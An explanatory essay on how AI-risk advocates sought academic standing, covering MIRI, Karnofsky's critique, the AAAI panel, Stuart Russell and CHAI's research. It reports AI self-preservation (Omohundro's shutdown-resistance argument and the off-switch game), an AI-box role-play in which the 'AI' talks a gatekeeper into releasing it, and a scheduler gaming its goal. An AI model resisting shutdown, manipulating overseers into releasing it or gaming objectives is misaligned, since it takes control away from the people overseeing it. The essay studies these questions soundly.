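# Building academic respectability for AI risk through credentialed researchers

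## The plan to win over experts first

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable irreversible catastrophe, chiefly because people lose control of it. Before 2023, those who worried about it mostly took their case to AI researchers and other recognised experts, and much less to the general public. They did so because laypeople, charitable funders and government ministers cannot check the argument themselves, and so judge it by who is making it. The machines in question have not been built, so there is no accident record, and the argument depends on technical premises that few outsiders can judge.

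Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling program the goal of shortening its waiting list. The program could fit in more patients each day, or it could make appointments so hard to book that patients give up. If nothing in its instructions counts against the second method, either one meets the goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. AI safety is the wider field of research meant to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, from ordinary malfunctions to loss of control.

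In the hospital, somebody notices and switches the program off. The worry is about systems that can't be stopped this way, above all a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at such work could design an even better machine. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later argued that advanced systems would converge on certain dangerous subsidiary goals, including resistance to being switched off, since a scheduler can't shorten any lists while it is off.

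### Judging the speaker

Holden Karnofsky (2011) gave a frank account of how a funder responds to such an argument. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which advises donors on charities, was interviewing staff of the Singularity Institute, the small group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence but doubted that the institute's work would help. Because he knew so little about AI research, he gave his own doubts little weight and looked at the views of people who ought to know better. The more famous among them mostly ignored the institute, and those he knew personally shared his doubts. The staff responded by naming people, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By their account, Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found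 none and had become a donor. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

In 2012 Karnofsky went further and treated the lack of prominent supporters as evidence against the Singularity Institute. He wrote in a critique, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, that the institute ought to have won more impressive endorsements if it argued such enormous claims well. That inference holds only if the relevant experts have examined the argument and feel free to give their opinion of it. Karnofsky had conceded in the interview that he might have seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments because the people best placed to give them were ignoring it. Experts may also not have felt free to speak, since GiveWell's blog (2010) had already carried the complaint that many people laughed off any discussion of the subject.

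Famous supporters were not enough either. Alexander recalled that around 2007 most people told him to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in AI risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, people objected instead that none of them was an AI researcher. *Popular Science* ran a headline claiming that Gates feared AI but AI researchers knew better. The cause therefore needed credentialed researchers, people who had earned their standing in a relevant field before, and independently of, anything they said about AI risk. Alexander compiled a list of them, limited to full professors with many highly cited papers and well-respected scientists at large companies, all working in AI and machine learning. Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, shared his criteria with readers of the Future of Life Institute (FLI),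 which had held a conference in Puerto Rico that January and issued an open letter. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a guide for lay readers, presents the credentials of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom before its explanations.

Surveys of experts can be misread. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues how far off superintelligence was, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and he took this as a reason for calm. Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had chosen the same answer and was still worried.

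### Five steps from one voice to a government

The expert route is the strategy of persuading credentialed researchers first and relying on their standing to influence colleagues, funders and governments. Pieced together from what its supporters wrote and did, it has five steps:

1. A respected researcher says in public that AI risk deserves serious study.
2. Colleagues find that working on the subject no longer harms a career.
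3. Funders offer money, and researchers use it to produce papers.
4. As the work accumulates, experts come to agree.
5. Governments act on the experts' advice.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A famous professor may speak up without other researchers following. Grants may fund useful papers by researchers who never address extinction. Experts may agree that safety research is worthwhile but disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and a minister who hears only that "experts agree" won't learn about the disagreement.

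The third step has the most precedent. In a study published by his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) examined how philanthropists had tried to grow young fields, among them bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. The main lesson was that the obvious methods often work. When funders pay for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, a field tends to develop. The sums need not be large at first. As late as August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

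Muehlhauser also looked at failures, including cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. According to one cryonicist's history, which may be biased, established cryobiologists passed over colleagues linked to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies, asked some to resign and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out. If the story is even roughly right, a fellowship is poor compensation for such treatment, so money works best once the second step has gone well.

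### What researchers know about each other

Whether a subject harms a career depends less on what researchers think of it than on what they believe their colleagues think. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander repeated a story from one of the talks. A postdoctoral researcher pursued his interest in AI safety in secret because he was afraid his professor would find out. He later learned that the professor was also researching it in secret, afraid that everyone else would find out. The story is secondhand and anonymous, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

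At first, the postdoc and the professor each know only of their own interest in AI risk. Suppose the postdoc sees a draft on the professor's desk and realizes that both are interested. The professor still doesn't know about the postdoc's interest and keeps hiding. If a friend then tells the professor about the postdoc, both know that both are interested, but neither knows that the other knows, and a cautious person in either position may still keep quiet. If the professor then raises the subject at a group meeting and the postdoc joins in, their shared interest becomes common knowledge, which means that each knows about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Their opinions of AI haven't changed, but voicing them is now less risky.

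Public acts by respected people therefore matter more than private ones. An email from Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, might persuade one colleague. If he says the same thing on a conference stage, every listener can see that the others have heard it too. Public statements could apparently reveal concern that already existed. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as finding that senior people who had never shown any worry in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. It is hard to say how many there were, because Russell was by then a known advocate and colleagues may have agreed with him out of courtesy.

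The mechanism also works when people don't actually agree. Alexander credited the 2017 conference with creating common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". "Common belief" would be the more accurate term, since nobody can know something false. People may applaud in public for views they don't hold, so a sceptic in the audience may leave thinking he is alone in his view, as the postdoc once did.

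### When governments listen

Political scientists have a theory of how experts move governments, the last step of the plan. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, Peter Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy project. One case in the same issue concerns the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. Officials had to decide what to do about a hypothesised threat to an invisible layer miles above the earth, and they could not judge from political experience what a ban on chlorofluorocarbons would achieve.

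Haas argued that uncertainty leads officials to seek out experts. Officials often recognise how little they understand only after a crisis or shock, and then they want someone to interpret what is happening, since raw data would not help them. Experts can trace causes and effects, show how one problem affects another, help a government work out where its own interests lie, and draft policy. Haas also recognised that leaders sometimes consult experts for political reasons, such as to justify a decision they have already made or to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong. They may even use estimates of how serious a danger is to defend waiting. And when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, a policy's political merits tend to count for more than its technical ones. Experts on AI risk therefore have to agree before they advise, because a minister facing a divided field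 can pick the expert whose opinion suits him.

Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, put even more weight on unity. She hypothesized that more cohesive communities of experts have more influence on policy because a united group seems more legitimate, and she left this for others to test. She also cited David Toke and Ronald Krebs, who argued that scholars had taken experts' access to decision-makers too much for granted. Krebs added that experts might be serving their own professional interests, and James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop held that experts end up bargaining like any other political actor. Cross accepted that experts lose authority when their policy goals come from some motive other than their knowledge. AI researchers are open to that suspicion because many work for companies with a stake in regulation.

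Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took five conditions for persuasiveness from Cross's summary of the literature and asked whether people working on AI met them. He thought they largely did. The issue was complex, new and politically prominent. The community had access to senior figures in companies and governments. It had got involved early, and its activism in 2015 had helped set the terms of debate before governments wrote their principles and strategies. It was also fairly united and had high professional status. The remaining condition, "policy field coherence", covers respected quantitative data, goals that fit existing institutions, and a subject that lies more in natural systems than social ones. Belfield stretched "natural" to "technical" and pointed to measurements of bias and error in machine-learning systems.

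Belfield, a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is a sympathetic judge, and his verdict covers far more than AI risk. His "AI community" includes campaigners and technology workers as well as researchers, and several of the successes he lists have little to do with expert advice. In April 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew it. Belfield also attributes victories of this kind to the scarcity of AI specialists, who were so hard to replace that employers had to bargain with them. A company in that position may give way to its staff without learning anything from them.

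For AI risk in the narrow sense, the demand for data is the hardest to meet. Belfield noted that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had no figures on the humanitarian damage and would get none until armies used the weapons. A catastrophe that ends human control presents a worse problem, because nobody could use the figures afterwards. Belfield also expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became less novel and more political. He left open whether the community would stay united as it grew beyond people who had all been to the same small conferences.

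A campaign of mass persuasion would have started with voters and relied on them to press governments. Such a campaign need not wait for experts to agree, and it aims directly at reach, the number of non-experts who hear a message, understand it and treat it as important. But the response to Gates, Hawking and Musk suggested that if a public campaign began before AI researchers were convinced, journalists would find and quote researchers who disagreed. A popular movement might also have called for bans on AI research. Alexander thought that idea idiotic and said the leaders of the AI risk movement rejected it too. The two approaches overlap somewhat. Haas observed that scientific findings sometimes reach the news and jolt the public and officials together, and climate scientists, whose example later influenced work on AI, both established a consensus and publicised it.

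## 2000–2013: a concern without academic standing

The Singularity Institute spent its first decade outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was twenty when he founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean roughly what researchers now call "aligned". He realized only over the next few years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. An AI professor of the time would have seen a few unknown people who planned to build a superhuman machine and also worried about what it might do.

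Yudkowsky's way of publishing did little to change that impression. He posted his main papers, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), online and discussed his ideas on mailing lists. In 2002 he twice played an AI locked in a box and persuaded a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out, but he kept the conversations secret, so sceptics could not examine them. His closest approach to academic publishing was two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Nick Bostrom co-edited.

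Yudkowsky was much better at finding an audience. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006, and he wrote long series of essays on rationality for the website Less Wrong, as well as a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The investor Peter Thiel gave money. This all brought in donors and volunteers but earned little respect from academic computer scientists.

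### The AAAI panel

Leading AI researchers did discuss the question among themselves in these years. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the two chairs and 23 other participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni, whose later poll on superintelligence Stuart Russell disputed. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the list. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

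One of the panel's three subgroups covered short-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, another covered law and ethics, and the third, "Pace, Concerns, Control", covered AI risk. The third subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the "intelligence explosion", Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about such an explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and returning attention to nearer-term problems.

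The panel's verdict was about the worst available result for anyone hoping to persuade experts first, because a respected group had made its scepticism common knowledge. It also weakens the excuse that experts had never looked at the argument, though it is unclear how closely they looked. Horvitz and Selman referred to a rationale for the scientists' comfort but didn't explain it, beyond remarking that AI researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

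The panel did agree that more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. A safety researcher could have cited either recommendation in a grant application, but no field developed from them.

Part of the explanation is that the panel saw no emergency. Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly as an echo of the 1975 meeting there, at which molecular biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, but they insisted that the parallel extended only to the social responsibility of scientists. The biologists had a powerful new technique and had recently imposed a moratorium on its use. AI, by contrast, was advancing gracefully, and some panelists thought that the sense of urgency came from non-experts,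 prompted by things like a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity is Near*. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He thought a good fraction of researchers changed their minds over the following five years, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. If he is right, better advocacy in 2009 might have achieved little, because the panel met before those advances.

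The panel also had little follow-up after its meeting. Six of its members joined the chairs to present highlights in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena that July (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion. Horvitz and Selman had described their report as interim, with a final one to follow, but the version Springer published in its 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* was still the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

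Horvitz's own follow-up was much broader than AI risk. In early 2014 he proposed a century-long study to Stanford University, with a standing committee and a new assessment every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) outlined 18 topics for it, from privacy and warfare to neuroscience. One was loss of control, which he wanted studied partly because he thought anxieties needed addressing "even if they are unwarranted". But he expected the harm from delays in using good AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. A programme like this could monitor the whole field, but it gave nobody a particular reason to start a career in alignment.

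### Learning to write for journals

The institute's supporters meanwhile tried to get their ideas into academic journals. Their best early success came through the Singularity Summit, which brought in David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind. In 2010 he published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises that critics could attack one at a time: that people will build a machine as intelligent as a human, that this will lead to a more intelligent machine, and that this in turn will lead to machines far beyond human intelligence. Philosophers could now cite a colleague on the subject, but Chalmers didn't have the standing in computer science to settle whether computer scientists should worry. When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, he told them that their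 own publications were in philosophy, which he considered of questionable relevance.

Luke Muehlhauser, who years later studied the growth of young fields for Open Philanthropy, came to the subject partly through Chalmers. In 2011, before he worked for the institute, he complained on Less Wrong that it had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. He thought journal articles would make it look less like a cult and would impress donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal paper. He also expected them to attract criticism, some of it useful, and to save the staff from repeatedly answering the same elementary questions.

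He advised finding a co-author with a university post and a long publication record, reading hundreds of articles to pick up the style, citing the existing literature, sending drafts to the philosophers they discussed, and starting with less prestigious journals. Above all, he advised against inventing terms. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He wrote that a person who wants a diamond but reaches for the wrong box has a "volition" for the box that holds it. Philosophers already had a large literature on such wishes, which they called "informed desires". Yudkowsky also wrote "spread" and "muddle" where they would have written "uncertainty" and "inconsistency". A busy academic who came across these terms and saw no reply to the standard objections would give up.

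Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He answered that he wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers working towards human-level AI, not philosophers. Muehlhauser pointed out that these researchers read journals. Yudkowsky also said that only he and his colleague Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book. Muehlhauser had little respect for the academics he wanted to win over. He thought the field of machine ethics had not yet caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001.

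By the time of Karnofsky's interview, the staff were deliberately trying to publish. Shulman and Anna Salamon were looking to place the group's ideas wherever in academia they might fit, in order to raise its prestige. The whole organisation spent roughly $500,000 a year. Karnofsky also asked for the evidence of ability an ordinary laboratory might offer, such as patents or products that sold. The staff objected that knowledge that helped people build AI might help them build an unsafe one. He replied that they could work in harmless areas like speech recognition or translation, where success would earn both money and prestige, but the staff disagreed.

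Universities offered another route to respectability. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, had Oxford's name and produced peer-reviewed papers and academic books, and he and Vincent Müller later surveyed AI researchers about when human-level machines might arrive. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Muehlhauser saw a division of labour in which Oxford supplied credibility while the Singularity Institute, less constrained by academic caution, pursued stranger research and recruited unusual people. This made the subject easier to raise among academics. But the best-known people involved were philosophers and an astronomer, and an AI researcher could still say that nobody in the field was worried. This began to change when Russell joined the Cambridge centre's advisory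 board; GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as a member.

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

In 2011, Karnofsky had given his own doubts little weight. After another year of talking to the institute's supporters and to knowledgeable critics, he decided that his doubts were more than a layman's misunderstandings, and he published them on Less Wrong on 11 May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made three objections to the argument itself.

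Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had designed a Friendly superintelligence and proved it safe, and that 100 brilliant people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also objected that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes, scores them and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best-scoring action by itself. He argued that if a superintelligence could run as a tool, people could use it safely and even ask it for help in designing a safe agent. Finally, he thought the institute's imagined future was so specific that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would probably be irrelevant.

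He then turned to the organisation's lack of impressive endorsements. Supporters had cited Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to him as endorsers. Karnofsky had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute: Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. He could find no public statement from either man supporting its specific claims. Donating to the institute or speaking at its events was therefore not evidence that a person accepted its argument, but Karnofsky said that clear statements from these two would move him somewhat. Tallinn had offered him something closer to such a statement the year before. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of human-level AI, as telling a conference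 in Oxford that AI developers ought to listen to Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky also questioned the institute's competence. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its members seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without having the achievements to match, and he suspected them of attributing disagreement to other people's lesser rationality when they should have re-examined their own case. He concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. He still considered reducing threats to human survival a promising area for philanthropy.

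By then Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, authorised three texts totalling 13,940 words. He conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its past management had been poor. He also agreed that it had few impressive endorsements, explaining that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them, and said he meant to change that. But he pointed out that the latest edition of Russell's textbook gave several pages to AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

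Yudkowsky conceded less about tools and agents. He argued that people have incentives to build agents because agents are powerful, and that if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. He added that a tool could have hidden dangers of its own, and that people would need experts in foreseeing such dangers whether they built tools or agents.

Muehlhauser's explanation for the missing endorsements weakens Karnofsky's inference, since experts nobody has approached can't be counted as having refused. But it is an awkward defence for a charity that existed partly to raise awareness of the danger. The AAAI panel had also been sceptical without any prompting from the institute, so asking more people might have produced more refusals. Karnofsky was not persuaded by the successes Muehlhauser listed, which included the rationality essays, the Harry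 Potter story and the Summit. He had enjoyed all three but wanted an organisation that looked impressive beside any charity asking for money, however few others worked on AI.

### From movement-building to research

Muehlhauser had argued that recruitment had to come first, because a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he declared that stage over, announcing "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and promising to spend a much larger share of new donations on research. He counted more than 30 research papers to date. The newsletter also announced the sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation.

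The new name came out of that sale. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to rename itself so that people would not confuse the two. The change was therefore partly a matter of trademarks, but the choice of a replacement had more to do with standing. MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director* acknowledged that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" gave little idea of what the organisation did, and called this an advantage because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The redesigned website followed in February 2013, with MIRI's research and advisers prominent on the front page.

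Changing the institute's habits took longer. In published notes of an October 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser described technical workshops and a line of work in mathematical logic that had come out of one of them (Open Philanthropy, 2013). But Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook.

MIRI later studied the history of scientists who had tried to police their own work. In two case studies from 2015, Katja Grace examined the 1975 Asilomar meeting and the physicist Leó Szilárd. Szilárd took out a secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and in 1939 he pressed fellow physicists to withhold results that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, published anyway. Szilárd's case is closer to AI risk than Asilomar is, because he acted years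 before anyone could build the weapon, while the biologists at Asilomar already had the technique that worried them. But he was a physicist appealing to physicists, and in 2013 MIRI still had no one of comparable standing in AI to make its case.

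## 2013–2019: Stuart Russell and the research he built

Stuart Russell had the standing that MIRI lacked. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries used by 2023, according to figures from its website that TIME repeated. Many of the researchers he hoped to persuade had learned AI from the book.

Russell seems to have come to the question of AI risk by himself, rather than being recruited by the small organisations worried about it, and to have taken part of his argument from them. His textbook came out in 1995 (Carnegie Council, 2020), five years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, and its closing chapter already had a short section called "What if we do succeed?" For a long time Russell did little with the question in public, and TIME dates his preoccupation with it to around 2013.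 By then he knew the movement's arguments, since the edition of the textbook that Muehlhauser had cited to Karnofsky discussed them.

### A full hall in Beijing

On 9 August 2013, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, Russell chaired a 90-minute discussion he had organised, called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" The journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for it. Members of the AAAI panel had presented their reassuring findings at the same conference four years earlier. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced the line-up: its own Anders Sandberg, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, and Sebastian Thrun, a developer of Google's driverless car who had also sat on the AAAI panel.

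Russell began *The Future of AI*, his slides for the session, by asking why anyone does AI research. He answered that researchers want to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and believe they can succeed. He then quoted I. J. Good on the last invention humanity need ever make, and wrote that success would be "the biggest event in human history", adding on the next slide, "and perhaps the last event in human history". This was a clever way to address AI researchers because they only had to take their own ambitions seriously, not accept anybody's forecast.

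Bryson (2013) wrote in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that several panellists wondered whether everyone would go sightseeing, since it was Friday afternoon and no contributed talks remained. But the hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. The discussion was intense but cordial, and part of it concerned whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist, whom Bryson didn't name, objected that disasters destroy only some group of people and never everyone, and she answered that groups were getting bigger. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. The full hall is good evidence that people were curious, but nobody polled the audience, and Thrun was still extremely optimistic.

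In April 2014 Russell took the warning to general readers in an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. The article also used the "biggest event" line. The BBC credited the line to both Russell and Hawking in its blurb for Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, but Russell had used it on his slides eight months before the article. People who objected that Hawking was not an AI researcher overlooked that Russell, his co-author, was one.

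The clearest case of somebody recruiting Russell concerns autonomous weapons rather than AI risk. TIME reported that Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013 and that he afterwards campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His formal ties to the organisations working on AI risk came after Beijing. He had joined the Cambridge centre's advisory board by February 2014. According to MIRI's July 2015 post *An Astounding Year*, he and Bart Selman, the co-chair of the AAAI panel, had become MIRI research advisers in the previous few weeks. By then he had been making the case in public for nearly two years.

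Some of Russell's best material came from the movement. When Wolchover (2015) interviewed him for *Quanta Magazine*, he said the most convincing argument for concern was the difficulty of giving a very capable optimiser the right goal. He illustrated this with Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into a junkyard of them.

### Money for a centre

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Its launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August. Its first large grant came from Open Philanthropy (2016), which recommended $5,555,550 over five years. This covered only part of the funding Russell hoped for. He had estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million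 a year.

Russell already had roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that was committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for about $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, partly because such grants were very competitive.

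The funder's reasons closely followed the plan of persuading experts first. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to establish safety research as part of machine learning, and to help researchers learn about the subject and consider a career in it. It also thought Russell was more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, which shows how few other professors a funder could have chosen.

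Russell's collaborators were also respected researchers, including Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Even so, Open Philanthropy saw only a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. In 2021 it renewed its support with a larger grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the grant as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in 2024.

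### A robot that doesn't know the goal

By the time CHAI opened, Russell had an idea for it to work on. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, the idea came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He was on sabbatical, travelling to a choir rehearsal and listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI should support human moments like this one, which nobody could write down as an objective. He later told the journalist de Quetteville much the same story.

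The idea was a criticism of how Russell's own field worked. Under what he calls the "standard model", people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He explained the problem in a podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the airport doesn't add that the driver should avoid hitting pedestrians, because the driver knows. A machine, like the hospital's scheduling program, has none of this shared background. Russell said his field "forgot uncertainty about the objective", even though it had spent years on machines that reason under uncertainty about the world.

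Russell already had some of the tools. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had worked on since 1998, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Russell's group, gave two reasons why a robot can't simply learn people's values this way and adopt them as its own. First, a robot that observes people in the morning and adopts their goals will try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as efficiently as possible, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will slow down, explain and show where the spare beans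 are.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter, θ, which represents what the human values. The human learns θ at the start, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. On every turn both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action, and then the state changes. Because both receive the human's reward, the robot does well only by finding out what she values, and she benefits from helping it.

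An example from the paper shows why the human should teach the robot. She makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49, and the robot starts by treating every possible preference as equally likely. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips, probably by a good margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about four more than if she had made two paperclips.

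Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in such a game can play the best strategy using only the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ, without a record of everything that has happened. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players who each have private information, although it can still be very hard to solve.

The paper did as much for the subject's respectability as for its theory. It mentions AI's long-term implications for humanity in one sentence, citing Bostrom, then discusses self-driving cars and personal assistants. Its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a graduate student, and it appeared at Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers could judge its theorems without having an opinion about extinction. The second step of the expert route needed alignment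 work like this, which a young researcher could list on a CV. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had set out a wider research agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

### The off-switch game

Russell condensed Omohundro's argument about a machine's incentive to resist shutdown into "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that incentive.

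In their game the robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out some action at once, bypassing the human; it can switch itself off; or it can announce the action and wait, so that the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot is trying to get the best result for the human but doesn't know what the action is worth to her. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is worth +10 at 0.6, and the chance that it is worth −20 at 0.4. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

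| The robot's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly informed human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 6 − 14e |

A robot does best to defer to a perfectly informed human because she allows its action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If she switches the robot off, that is evidence that the action was a mistake, whereas a power cut caused by lightning would not be. More generally, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

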